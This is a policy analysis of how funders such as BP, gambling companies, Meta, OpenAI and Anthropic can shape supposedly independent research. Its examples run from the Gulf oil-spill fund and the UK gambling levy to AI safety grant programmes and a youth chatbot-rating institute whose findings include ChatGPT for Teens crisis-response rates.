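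Preregistration was designed to protect readers from selective reporting by researchers. Someone who measures twenty outcomes and uses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance should expect about one false positive even if there was no real effect, and might be tempted to report only that one. A public plan makes this much harder to hide. A registered report also stops a journal from rejecting a study because the result was dull, or a nervous author from withholding it. These protections help when a company is involved, because they make it difficult to suppress an unwelcome finding once the study has begun.

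A public plan doesn't ensure that researchers judge harms and benefits by the same standard. In another part of the 2020 election project, people who stopped using Facebook voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less, with a p-value of 0.015. This would normally count as significant, but it no longer did after the team corrected for having tested many outcomes. The correction was good practice, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Meta's researchers had used ordinary thresholds when they reported that Facebook increased voter turnout, and a looser one when they reported benefits to well-being. Across the published results, Meta's benefits were therefore easier to establish than its harms, even if no single study had broken a rule.

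Researchers also depart from their plans. One of the 2020 papers disclosed about three dozen deviations, most of which may have been sensible. But the academics could disclose only changes they had made or knew about. They had registered their experiment, but Meta had registered nothing about its algorithm, and Meta made the change that mattered most. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could in principle improve its product while it knows researchers are watching and then change it back. There is no good evidence that Meta did this in 2020, when it had an obvious public reason to change its algorithm.

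Bak-Coleman and colleagues also worry that a company can analyse its own data privately and offer a partnership only on questions where it already knows the answer is harmless. The Instagram pilot partly protects against this, because outsiders chose the exact hypotheses and measure teenagers' well-being with their own surveys. Meta has no part in the analysis, so it would struggle to doctor the activity records to make unhappy teenagers look like everyone else. Future partnerships should copy this separation.

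It doesn't protect against ordinary mistakes, which would tend to help Meta even if nobody intended it. If Instagram sometimes records the wrong time for a session, or loses some of the posts a teenager viewed, the errors will usually make any link between Instagram use and unhappiness look weaker than it is. A registered report would then guarantee publication of a reassuring result, and peer reviewers would have checked everything except how the company prepared the data.

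Meta could reduce these risks by giving someone outside the company a description of its ranking system and of how it would process the records before a study began, and then logging every later change that might affect the results. It could show the log to the researchers and journal editors without making trade secrets public. Someone would also have to check the records against a source that Meta does not control, for example by asking some participants to let their phones record what Instagram showed them.

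## Money the payer cannot take back: an oil-spill research fund, a gambling levy and a company trust

A payer that cannot veto a paper can still refuse to pay for the next one. BP, Britain's gambling companies and Meta have funded outside work under rules meant to prevent this. BP promised ten years of funding for research on its 2010 oil spill. British gambling companies must by law pay a levy, whatever the research finds. Meta put money into a trust for its Oversight Board, outsiders who review the company's decisions about what people may post. Meta cannot take that money back, but it can decline to add more, and in 2026 the Board's staff were expecting layoffs.

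### BP's ten-year promise

In April 2010 an explosion destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and BP's well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for months. On 24 May, BP promised $500 million over ten years for what became the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative (GoMRI). The company had a strong motive to influence the results, because public authorities were assessing the environmental damage to claim compensation for it.

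People argued about who would control the money before most of it was spent. According to *From disaster to understanding*, a history by people involved in the programme, the programme began when BP's chief scientist phoned Rita Colwell, a former director of the US National Science Foundation. The two scientists wanted neither BP nor the governors of the Gulf states to influence which studies won money or what researchers published. But in June the White House announced that BP would work with the governors on the plan, which created a risk that politicians would steer the money to universities in their own states. BP had meanwhile begun to hand out fast-track grants, which it said included $10 million to the Florida Institute of Oceanography and $5 million to Louisiana State University. It did not sign a contract for the other $450 million until March 2011.

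BP signed that contract with the Gulf of Mexico Alliance, a non-profit whose members are the five governors. Under the contract, which GoMRI (2015) published with annotations, a research board of 20 scientists ran the programme, and BP and the Alliance each appointed ten. Members needed a recognised research record, and neither BP's employees nor political appointees could serve. Colwell was the first chair.

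The board alone chose the winning projects, after outside experts reviewed the applications. It did not have to consult BP or the Alliance. Under the contract, most lead institutions were expected to be in the Gulf states, but the board had to pick the best applicant wherever it was. Applicants had to certify that BP had not suggested any part of their project.

Researchers could publish without BP's approval. If they had asked BP for confidential information, they had to show BP the draft 60 days before publishing, and BP could delete only that information. BP could also ask for a delay of up to 60 days while a university applied for a patent.

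GoMRI required its researchers to submit their data to a public archive and to state in each paper where readers could find the data. The Health Effects Institute only encourages its researchers to put their data online. BP's scientists could search GoMRI's archive for mistakes, as could anyone who thought a study favored BP.

BP kept more power over the board and the agenda. It could remove any of its ten appointees at any time without giving a reason, even after an unwelcome finding, though that would have been embarrassing. When the board could not reach a consensus, a decision needed the votes of two-thirds of its members, or 14 of the 20. BP's appointees and the Alliance's could therefore each block a decision, but neither group could make one alone. If a deadlock left some of a year's money unspent, BP no longer had to distribute it through GoMRI. It could carry the money over to a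 later year or, after consulting the board, find another way to spend it on the programme's goals.

BP also had to agree to any change in the research themes, and both BP and the Alliance had to agree to the text of each call for proposals. The five themes covered how oil spreads, how it breaks down, what it does to wildlife and habitats, how to detect it and clean it up, and how spills affect public health. Research on several of these could easily have produced findings that hurt BP. But no theme covered why wells blow out or how to prevent blowouts, and the board could not add that subject unless BP agreed.

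The money was less secure than the ten-year promise suggests. BP paid researchers' expected costs every quarter instead of handing over the $500 million at the start, and the total was not adjusted for inflation. At 2% inflation, the $50 million for the last year would have bought about 16% less than the $50 million for the first. BP could end the contract if the board judged the research to be poor, if projects strayed from the call for proposals, or if someone misused the money. BP had to give 90 days' notice of its concerns, but it alone decided whether the response was satisfactory.

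These grounds did not include an unwelcome finding. But if BP had stopped paying because of one, the Alliance would have had to take BP to arbitration while researchers waited for their salaries. With a trust, the payer would have to go to court to get its money back.

As far as the public record shows, BP kept paying, which counts in GoMRI's favour. Nobody seems to have published an independent evaluation of whether the studies it funded were more favourable to BP than spill studies funded by others. That comparison would be the best test of the design, and the public archive should make it easier.

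The same spill also produced a fund over which the companies had less control. The Gulf Research Program, run by the National Academy of Sciences, received $500 million from penalties on the companies involved. According to Newswise's *GCOOS-RA members appointed to board implementing Gulf research plan*, the money was to be held in an independent endowment and used over 30 years. The programme's goals include making oil production safer, which GoMRI's themes did not cover. The companies owed the money as a penalty, so they had no contract through which to negotiate the agenda.

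### Britain's gambling levy

Until 2025, gambling companies in Britain had to give money every year to organisations working on research, education or treatment, but each company could choose which ones. The main criticism was that a charity could lose its donors if it published something embarrassing, because a company could switch to a friendlier charity and still comply with its licence.

The old requirement ended on 31 March 2025 and the levy began on 6 April, according to the Gambling Commission's *Annual report 2024 to 2025*. The Commission, which regulates the industry, now collects the money under ministers' direction. Most companies pay a percentage of their gross gambling yield, roughly the stakes they keep after paying out winnings. The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* page lists the rates.

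| Type of business | Rate |
|---|---|
| Most online operators, gambling software | 1.1% |
| Casinos and betting on land | 0.5% |
| Racecourse bookmakers, bingo halls, adult gaming centres | 0.2% |
| Family entertainment centres, pool betting, gambling machines, society lotteries | 0.1% |

The National Lottery is exempt. An online casino with a yield of £100 million owes £1.1 million, regardless of whether last year's research found online casinos harmless or dangerous.

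The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year. Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. The research share is about £24 million a year, well over twice the Health Effects Institute's total income. Fixing the share protects research from ministers who would rather spend the money on clinics, which help people sooner and are more popular.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder, gets most of the research money and awards the grants. It has begun with a coordination centre, research partnerships and rapid reviews of existing evidence. The Gambling Commission gets a small share for studies that inform its regulation. The Racing Post's *Government confirms plans to introduce new £100 million levy on gambling operators* reported that the industry has no say in how the money is spent.

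Gambling companies can still lobby ministers to cut the rate. This is harder than ending donations to a charity, because a cut would have to be public and would apply to every company in a category. But the funding now depends on the government, and a government that wants more tax revenue from gambling might not be eager to fund research that could shrink the industry. The levy also doesn't give researchers access to the companies' records.

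The change was slow and left charities uncertain. Companies had until October 2025 to make their first payment, six months after the old requirement ended. In December the government announced how much the levy had raised, and an MP who welcomed the announcement said there were still "genuine questions" about who would get the money (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Evans (2026) reported in *OHID expands gambling-harm funding to £39.7 million across 40 organisations* that the health department was still making provisional awards for prevention in November 2026, 19 months after the levy began.

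GamCare, a large charity that supports people with gambling problems, increased its reserves to £16 million as it moved from voluntary funding to the levy, according to *GamCare Reserves Hit £16m Ahead Of Levy Shift* (2026). It seems to have prepared for the new money arriving late. The increase also suggests that the transition did not leave every charity short of cash, though smaller ones may have found it harder to save.

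The levy has removed each company's power to choose who gets its money, but it is too early to tell whether this has changed what researchers find. New research programmes take time to set up. The Sheffield Addictions Research Group's *A Co-produced Research Partnership to Transform the UK Gambling Harm Support* (September 2026) describes a 12-month project to agree on priorities and write a proposal for a four-year programme, which probably cannot start before the second half of 2027.

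### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board decides whether Meta was right to remove or keep particular posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and recommends changes to the company's policies. Meta has promised to follow its decisions on individual posts. The Board does not do research, but it is relevant here because Meta tried to protect it, if its decisions displeased the company, by paying for it through a trust.

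Meta committed $130 million to the trust in 2019. According to Fortune (2021), the money was supposed to last six years, or about $22 million a year. Meta promised another $150 million in 2022. The Oversight Board said at the time that the contributions were irrevocable and that the trust could spend them only on the Board's work.

The trust agreement, as amended in December 2025, also protects the Board's members from dismissal by Meta (Oversight Board, 2025). The managers of the company that runs the Board can end a member's contract only if the trustees consent. This is a limited check, because the trustees are automatically the managers who make that decision. In practice, a member's job depends on the trustees' willingness to resist Meta.

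Meta appoints the trustees and chooses their chair. Trustees serve a first term of two years and then terms of three. Meta can tell a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, in the last six months of any term. It can also do so at the start of each three-year term, and the December amendment appears to have extended that period from six months to twelve. That would let Meta replace a trustee during half of each three-year term, up from a third. The trustees have to make such amendments themselves, so they presumably agreed to this one.

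Meta must also consent before the trustees amend the agreement, adopt a new investment plan, form another company or move money to a similar trust. Meta could use some of these powers to stop trustees from wasting the money. They also make it harder for the Board to leave Meta.

The agreement's largest gap is that it doesn't require Meta to keep contributing. Platformer's April 2026 article *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cited unnamed sources who said Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year, planned further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might then stop funding it. Meta had also been referring fewer cases. One option under discussion was for the trust to set up a new body to work for other platforms, but the agreement apparently requires Meta to approve it.

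These cuts are hard to reconcile with Meta's 2024 promise of at least $30 million a year for three years, unless it had been paying more. In May 2026 Meta added $13 million, according to Reuters. Paolo Carozza, the Board's co-chair, wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that this secured the Board's operations through 2028. At $30 million a year, $13 million would last about five months, so the Board must have had other money left or be planning to spend much less.

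Meta may not have meant the cuts as punishment. It was reducing costs to pay for AI data centres and had been moving moderation from people to automated systems. But the Board had often criticised the company. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its "supreme court"* (2026) recounts that in March 2026 the Board warned that Community Notes, the user-written notes with which Meta had replaced professional fact-checkers in the United States, were no proper substitute for fact-checking. News of the cuts came the next month. The timing does not establish Meta's motives, but Board members who want funding after 2028 now have a reason to be careful about what they write.

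### What each payer could still withhold

| | GoMRI | Gambling levy | Oversight Board trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $500 million | Just under £120 million in the first year, about £24 million of it for research | $130 million at first, then several top-ups |
| Duration | About ten years | No fixed end | Funded through 2028 |
| Who sets the agenda | Research board, within themes BP had agreed to | UKRI and the regulator, for research | The Board, using appeals from users and cases from Meta |
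| What happens at the end | Programme closes and unspent money returns to BP | Payments continue unless the government changes the law | Meta decides whether to pay more |

The form of payment affects how much money a payer can withhold. Suppose an institute spends $20 million a year and publishes a finding that hurts its only payer. The payer might fund the institute through a gift renewed every year, a ten-year trust or a permanent endowment, all providing the same yearly income. The table shows how much of the next five years' $100 million budget the payer could withhold in response.

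| When the institute publishes | Yearly gift | Ten-year trust | Permanent endowment |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 2 | $100 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| End of year 7 | $100 million | $40 million | Nothing |
| End of year 10 | $100 million | $100 million | Nothing |

A ten-year trust protects an institute well at first, but by its last day the payer has as much leverage as a yearly donor would. The institute's managers know the end date in advance, so they may become cautious years before the money runs out. After Meta's top-up in May 2026, the Oversight Board had money for about half of the next five years.

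GoMRI partly avoided this problem because it was meant to close, so its researchers had no second round of BP money to hope for from the same programme. A payer could copy this by ruling out renewal at the start, though an institute that is certain to close will struggle to keep good staff in its last years.

If investments earn 4% a year after inflation and the institute draws $20 million at the end of each year, the ten-year trust needs about $162 million at the start and the permanent endowment needs $500 million. BP's whole commitment, paid at once, could have supported $20 million of research a year forever instead of $50 million a year for about a decade. The larger annual budget was probably the better choice for an oil spill, because researchers needed to collect samples before the oil dispersed. Research on a product that keeps changing needs funding for much longer. A levy can provide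 that funding without a large initial payment, as long as the government keeps collecting it.

An endowment also makes it harder to deal with a badly run institute. If the directors waste money or fund only their friends, the payer can't stop the funding, and neither can anyone else without going to court. GoMRI's board had to certify every year that each project was still doing what its researchers had promised. An endowed institute would need a similar check by someone other than the payer.

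AI developers could afford to endow a research institute, and this would remove one of their main sources of leverage. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluations of AI usually happen because a developer has volunteered or paid for them, and that the developer controls the terms either way. But an endowment would not give the institute access to the developer's models or records. GoMRI's scientists needed no such access because they could take a boat into the Gulf and collect their own water, mud and fish.

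## Grants from AI developers: the AI Safety Fund, the Alignment Project and OpenAI's mental-health programme

AI developers have paid for outside research through at least three grant programmes since 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped to set up the AI Safety Fund, which their own industry association now runs. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also support the Alignment Project, which a British government institute runs. OpenAI alone pays for a programme on AI and mental health, and it chose who received the grants. The Alignment Project has the best protection against a developer choosing the researchers, but it mostly funds work on how to build safer AI in future. Only OpenAI's programme is about how chatbots affect their current users.

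### The AI Safety Fund

The four companies that had founded the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers of the most capable models, started the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropic donors in October 2023. It began with more than $10 million. At first, an outside non-profit, the Meridian Institute, administered the fund independently of the Forum.

Meridian approached the first grantees instead of holding an open competition, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The grantees were to develop tests of what AI models can do and how dangerous they are. The fund would pay only for research on models that developers had already released. Outsiders rarely have access to unreleased models, but this restriction rules out testing a model while a bad result could still stop its release.

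Open competitions followed in late 2024. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year. A month later the fund invited proposals on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, for grants of up to $500,000. In both calls, the fund described itself as independent of its funders and promised that their critics could still win grants. Applicants had to satisfy a conflict-of-interest policy. Reviewers favoured plans to publish openly but allowed limits on findings that might be dangerous to share.

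The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported in December 2025 that 11 of more than 100 applicant teams had won grants. The grants totalled more than $5 million, an average of at least $450,000 each. Some of the work could embarrass a funder. Morgan State University, for example, is comparing how well people carry out cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools, and might find that a funder's model makes attackers much more effective. But none of the 11 projects is about how chatbots affect ordinary users, which is the issue in families' lawsuits against OpenAI.

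In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum, the companies' own association, took over the fund. This removed the fund's main safeguard, which was that companies that disliked a project would have had to put pressure on an outside body. The fund still has several funders, so a study that would hurt only OpenAI is better protected than one that would embarrass all four companies.

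There is no sign that the companies have used this power. The 11 winners had applied by the end of January 2025, while Meridian was still in charge, though the Forum did not say who made the final choice. The change matters more for the remaining money, which the Forum plans to spend on "narrowly-scoped" projects that address "urgent bottlenecks". The Forum will presumably decide for itself what is urgent.

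The Forum could share that decision with outsiders. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that technology companies helped to found, must have as many directors from non-profits as from companies. Its main corporate funding is general support, which a company cannot reserve for a particular project, according to its *Transparency and Governance*.

It is hard to tell what the AI Safety Fund has achieved. In 2024 it promised to publish its grantees' results on its website, but the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page now links only to news about the grants, not to any findings. Grantees may well have published elsewhere, but anyone checking whether the fund's studies favour its funders would have to find the papers one by one.

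### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund more alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the initial budget at more than £15 million and named Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, among the backers. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million ($7.5 million) of this, about a fifth. Microsoft, several philanthropic funders and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia also contributed.

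More than 800 teams applied and 60 won grants, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The average grant was about £450,000. The institute's researchers judged short outlines and shortlisted 101 of them. Each shortlisted team spent a few weeks improving its proposal with one of those researchers, known as a research sponsor. The institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that sponsors could not join the panel that assessed the final proposals, because they might favour the teams they had helped. The Health Effects Institute separates its two committees for much the same reason. After the panel's assessment, a selection board made the funding decisions.

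The rules for funders are looser. Each may score applications by its own criteria and set its own contract terms, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. A developer could use this freedom to pay only for research it liked. When applicants asked whether they would need permission to publish, the institute replied that it would depend on the funder and the type of project.

OpenAI probably had little influence on the first round. It joined after experts had reviewed the proposals, and its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says its money funds more of the projects that had already passed review. Anthropic had more opportunity to influence the selection because it was a backer before applications opened, but nothing suggests that it did.

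Members of the project's advisory board also have ties to developers and to a grantee. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that one member, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board. Another works at Google DeepMind, and a third, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the grants. The institute promised to consider conflicts of interest and left funding decisions to the selection board. The institute could settle any doubts by publishing who stepped aside from which decisions.

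Researchers whose grants come from the British government own their results and can spend the money on publishing them, but their funding is less secure. Under the standard contract of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the government pays monthly in arrears and can end a grant on 30 working days' notice without giving a reason, whereas BP could end its oil-spill contract only on specified grounds. Developers have no say in the government's decision to end a grant. But the government also wants people to adopt AI and has promoted the project as a way to build the necessary trust, so it might not welcome a finding that reduced that trust.

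Grantees can also get computing power. AWS promised up to £5 million in cloud credits, and Transformer reported that Anthropic would provide computing resources too. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page also lists API credits, which let researchers send requests to a developer's model much as a paying customer would. The support offered does not include unreleased models or records of users' conversations.

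Many of the winning projects need neither. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying which rules and incentives would keep AI systems under control, and a team at Stanford is testing a training method that should give more predictable results. OpenAI argues that developers are best placed to do research that needs the most capable models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can explore theory and unconventional ideas. This division of labour is sensible in some ways, but outsiders struggle to study the most capable models partly because developers control access to them. A developer that keeps this work in-house also decides what to publish.

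Better training methods would help every developer, so the Alignment Project has not yet tested whether its funders would tolerate unfavourable findings, and it may not do so soon. The UK government promised a second round for summer 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, but the institute later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. It still expects to offer other academic grants.

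### OpenAI's mental-health grants

On 1 December 2025 OpenAI offered up to $2 million for research on AI and mental health, with applications due by 19 December. It received more than 1,000 applications, according to OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025). A panel of "internal researchers and experts" reviewed them. OpenAI notified the winners in January 2026 but did not name them when it announced that the programme had closed.

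The grants were small, ranging from $5,000 to $100,000 according to *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms* (Matias and Epps, 2025). If every winner had received the maximum, the money would have covered 20 projects, about one in 50 of those that applied.

OpenAI invited research on the risks and benefits of AI, and wanted results that could inform its own safety work. Its examples included tests for AI models, accounts of how symptoms appear in a particular culture, and studies of slang that automated filters might miss. Such research could help ChatGPT detect a user's distress, which would be well worth $2 million, but it would not show whether ChatGPT had contributed to that distress.

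To find that out, researchers would need people's conversations over weeks or months, but OpenAI's announcement did not offer any usage data.

### The grantwashing argument

J. Nathan Matias of Cornell and Avriel Epps of the University of California, Riverside, who study technology's effects on people, call the programme "grantwashing". They use the term for a company giving a token sum to research that is bound to fail because the company withholds the information and resources the research needs. They do not claim to know whether OpenAI intended this, and they think the damage is the same either way.

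Their first complaint is that the grants are too small. Good research on mental-health harms requires a series of studies, large samples, access to patients and support for participants who may be at risk. In 2024 the median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918, more than six times OpenAI's maximum.

Small grants may pay for studies too small to detect harms that matter. Suppose that heavy chatbot use worsens depression by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect but an important one in a product with hundreds of millions of users. If a randomised study costs $300 per participant, a $100,000 grant would pay for about 330 people, giving the study only a 15% chance of detecting the harm at the usual threshold for statistical significance. To raise the chance to 80%, researchers would need about 3,100 people and $940,000.

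Matias and Epps consider the missing records an even bigger problem. OpenAI's researchers have reportedly found ways to identify users who may be in distress, so the company could help outsiders study those users while protecting their privacy. It could do this before European regulators decide whether the law requires it.

Weak studies can also do harm, because their inconclusive results create an impression of scientific doubt on questions where the company could be liable, and other researchers then have to clear up the confusion. Meanwhile, the grants reassure worried employees and make politicians less inclined to regulate. OpenAI announced its programme a week after its lawyers argued in court that it was not to blame for a California teenager's suicide. Matias and Epps compare this with Meta, which in 2019 gave $50,000 each to six scientists who studied safety and well-being on Instagram.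 According to a court ruling they quote, Meta's leaders were pressing its internal researchers to "amend their research to limit Meta's potential liability".

Finally, Matias and Epps argue that taking a company's money can damage trust in a researcher. In their own research, they found that grieving families who blame a technology company will not talk to scientists who take its money, so a researcher who accepts $5,000 may lose access to the people who know most about the harm. Opposing lawyers could also use the grant to attack a scientist who testified as an expert.

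Much of this is persuasive, but Matias and Epps go too far when they write that underfunded studies "inevitably" produce inconclusive results. Whether they do depends on the question. For a few thousand dollars, a researcher could find out whether ChatGPT misses teenagers' slang for self-harm by sending it test messages. Small teams could also pool their results. If ten teams each followed 330 people and used the same questionnaire, together they would have a good chance of detecting the slight harm in the example.

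Small open grants can also start research that nobody else would pay for. A junior researcher with an unusual idea and no track record is unlikely to win $600,000 from a public funder, but might after a promising pilot study. Such grants can also be quicker to award. OpenAI planned to announce its decisions within four weeks of the deadline, while Britain's health department was still making provisional awards 19 months after the gambling levy began. The 1,000 applications suggest that many researchers had ideas but no money to pursue them.

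This is a good reason to offer small grants, but a weaker reason to let the developer choose who gets them. OpenAI's choice of pilot studies could influence what public funders support years later, just as the tobacco lawyers' special projects may have influenced the Council's ordinary grants. OpenAI could have made small grants quickly and still let an outside panel choose the recipients.

### Three to five per cent of research budgets

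Matias and Epps want AI companies to give 3% to 5% of their annual research budgets to independent safety research. They credit the idea to Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, who borrowed it from the Human Genome Project. In 1990 that project's leaders set aside the same share of its research budget for independent work on the ethical, legal and social effects of genetics.

Meta also builds AI models, and the $43.8 billion it spent on research and development in 2024 shows how much money this could mean.

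| | Amount |
|---|---|
| 5% of Meta's 2024 research and development | $2.19 billion a year |
| 3% of Meta's 2024 research and development | $1.31 billion a year |
| AI Safety Fund, all funders, since 2023 | More than $10 million |
| OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project | $7.5 million |
| OpenAI's mental-health grants | Up to $2 million |
| Meta's 2019 grants for Instagram research | $300,000 |

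Even the lower share of one company's budget for one year would be more than 50 times the total of the actual grants in the table. Much of Meta's spending has nothing to do with AI, but if only a tenth of it counted, 3% would still be $131 million. OpenAI's mental-health programme and its contribution to the Alignment Project total $9.5 million. That would be 3% of a research budget of about $317 million, and OpenAI almost certainly spends far more than that.

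Researchers might struggle to spend $1.31 billion well. At the National Institute of Mental Health's median grant size, it would pay for about 2,000 grants a year, and there may not be enough good proposals or qualified reviewers. Starting with a much lower share and raising it over several years would be more practical. Basing the payment on revenue, as Britain's gambling levy roughly does, would also make sense, because a company could shrink its "research budget" by relabelling some of its research.

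The Human Genome Project is an imperfect model because it was a public programme with no product to sell and no customers who might sue. Matias and Epps themselves say that its ethics research worked, at least when researchers were free to challenge the genetics establishment, and a fixed percentage does not guarantee that freedom. A developer that gave 3% voluntarily and chose the grantees would have far more influence over the field than OpenAI has with $2 million.

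Their point about grieving families also applies to their own proposal. If developers paid for most research on chatbots, families might distrust almost every scientist in the field. A compulsory levy distributed by a public funder would reduce this problem, because researchers would owe nothing to any particular company.

A levy could also pay for research that does not need developers' records. Matias and Epps suggest that hospitals and clinics ask new patients about their AI use and enrol some of them in long-term studies. This would be expensive and slow, and patients may not remember exactly what a chatbot told them, but no developer could stop it by withholding data.

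## The Youth AI Safety Institute: chatbot ratings part-funded by chatbot makers

Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, also help fund the Youth AI Safety Institute, which tests their chatbots and tells parents how risky they are for teenagers. The institute gave ChatGPT its worst possible rating in October 2026, five months after naming the OpenAI Foundation as a funder. This is a good sign of independence, but the institute does not appear to have said how much each funder pays or on what terms. Its parent body, Common Sense Media, also campaigns for laws on the products the institute rates, and did so jointly with OpenAI in January 2026.

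### Who pays and who is in charge

Common Sense Media is an American non-profit best known for advising parents on films and video games. It launched the institute on 5 May 2026 with a budget of $20 million a year, as Duffy reported in *Child safety lab launching 'independent crash testing' for AI tools*. That budget is about one and a half times the Health Effects Institute's income.

Common Sense Media (2026) named Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest as "industry-related" funders, and several financiers and the Walton Family Foundation as philanthropic ones. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *We're crash-testing AI* page now also lists the Hewlett Foundation and the Bezos Family Foundation. Google, Meta and xAI, which make rival chatbots, are not listed.

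| | What the institute has made public | What it does not appear to have published |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Names of funders, total budget | Each funder's share, how long it has promised to pay, when it can stop |
| Questions and researchers | Funders have no say in standards or tests | Whether the parent body can overrule the institute, when staff must step aside |
| Data | Testers collect their own | Full transcripts of the tests |
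| Publication | Companies see findings early but cannot approve or edit them | The contract terms behind this promise, the corrections companies asked for |

The missing shares matter because they would show how much the institute depends on each funder. If the OpenAI Foundation gives $200,000 a year, the institute could lose the money with little effect, but if it gives $8 million, the director would have to consider the risk of layoffs before publishing a harsh rating of ChatGPT.

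The institute's board of advisers, chaired by the former US surgeon general Vivek Murthy, excludes current employees and affiliates of funders. This rule is sensible, but the board's role is only advisory. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, whose directors presumably have the final say over the institute's budget and leadership. The published rule does not mention those directors, the institute's staff, or advisers who own shares in a funder or used to work for one.

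### How the institute rates a chatbot

Testers open accounts as teenagers would, usually with the product's age protections switched on, and pose as users ranging from curious to vulnerable. They first ask the maker for information but finish the assessment even if it doesn't reply, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*. They write a new test plan for each product and often repeat prompts, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. None of this requires the company's records, so the institute has much more freedom than the academics who worked with Meta.

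The institute scores each product on eight principles, such as children's safety, learning and other benefits, and the use of personal data. It pays special attention to five severe harms that it calls Red Lines: suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation, dangerous substances, disordered eating and the reinforcement of delusions. It currently requires a product to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures.

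Staff set the overall rating, on a five-step scale from minimal to unacceptable risk, by judging how serious and how likely each harm is. They do not average scores, so good answers about algebra cannot offset dangerous ones about suicide. But small differences in judgement can change the result. A harm that happens occasionally counts as an unacceptable risk if staff call its consequences "severe", but only a high risk if they call them "significant", one step down. A funder could therefore benefit without asking for anything if a reviewer worried about next year's budget chose the milder word.

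People have done the testing so far. *Our first priorities* (Fowler, 2026) describes plans to automate some of it with two outside groups, Transluce and Humane Intelligence. The institute also intends to publish benchmarks, or standard tests, that developers can run on their own models. Automated tests would let it recheck a chatbot after every update and put the same questions to chatbots made by funders and non-funders. The institute accepts that a better score does not always mean less harm, which is also true of crash tests.

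The institute generally tests products after their release. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, Torney and Radesky wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that the institute had not yet had a chance to test it. The institute rated the product seven weeks later. It has since also asked OpenAI for access before release.

### Ratings from before and after the launch

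Some of the best-known ratings are older than the institute. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* page presented several of them as "early findings", including high-risk ratings for ChatGPT-5 and Gemini and an unacceptable-risk rating for Meta AI. The institute's own home page also mixes old and new ratings. The table separates the main ones.

| Date | Product | Risk rating | Does the maker, or its foundation, fund the institute? |
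|---|---|---|---|
| **Common Sense Media** | | | |
| October 2025 | ChatGPT | High | Yes |
| November 2025 | ChatGPT for mental-health support | Unacceptable | Yes |
| January 2026 | Grok | Unacceptable | No |
| March 2026 | Claude | Moderate | Yes |
| **The institute** | | | |
| May 2026 | AI mental-health apps | Varies by app | Several makers |
| July 2026 | Google's AI search features | Unacceptable | No |
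| October 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | Unacceptable | Yes |

Claude's rating deserves the most scrutiny. Common Sense Media published it six weeks before announcing Anthropic's funding, so the two organisations were probably already talking about money. The rating may still have been fair, since Anthropic makes Claude for adults and Claude may be safer than its rivals. Common Sense Media (2025) had also criticised Claude, along with ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, for failing to recognise young people's mental-health conditions. But as of late August 2026, the institute had not published a new rating of Claude since Anthropic became a funder.

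The rating of Google raises the opposite concern, that the institute might be too hard on companies that don't pay. The evidence for the rating was fairly strong. In July 2026 Common Sense Media reported that testers had run more than 2,600 searches on accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. Google's AI answers missed clear signs of suicidal thoughts and sometimes recommended an eating-disorder helpline that had closed in 2023. They also completed all 180 homework assignments that testers tried. Common Sense Media disclosed in its press release that makers of some tested products fund the institute, but it did not name them or mention that two of the institute's funders have ties to Google's competitors.

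### The dispute over ChatGPT for Teens

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of protections and study tools that OpenAI switches on for users it believes to be under 18. The institute had tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August, before the launch, so it could repeat the same prompts afterwards. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before the launch and half from after it. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor.

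| Share of replies to the 201 prompts that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Suggested a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to only about six prompts and could be chance. The fall in replies that named a hotline is harder to attribute to chance, because it was concentrated in a few subjects. On depression, for example, the share fell from 63% to 3%. But OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, so the new teen settings were not necessarily the cause.

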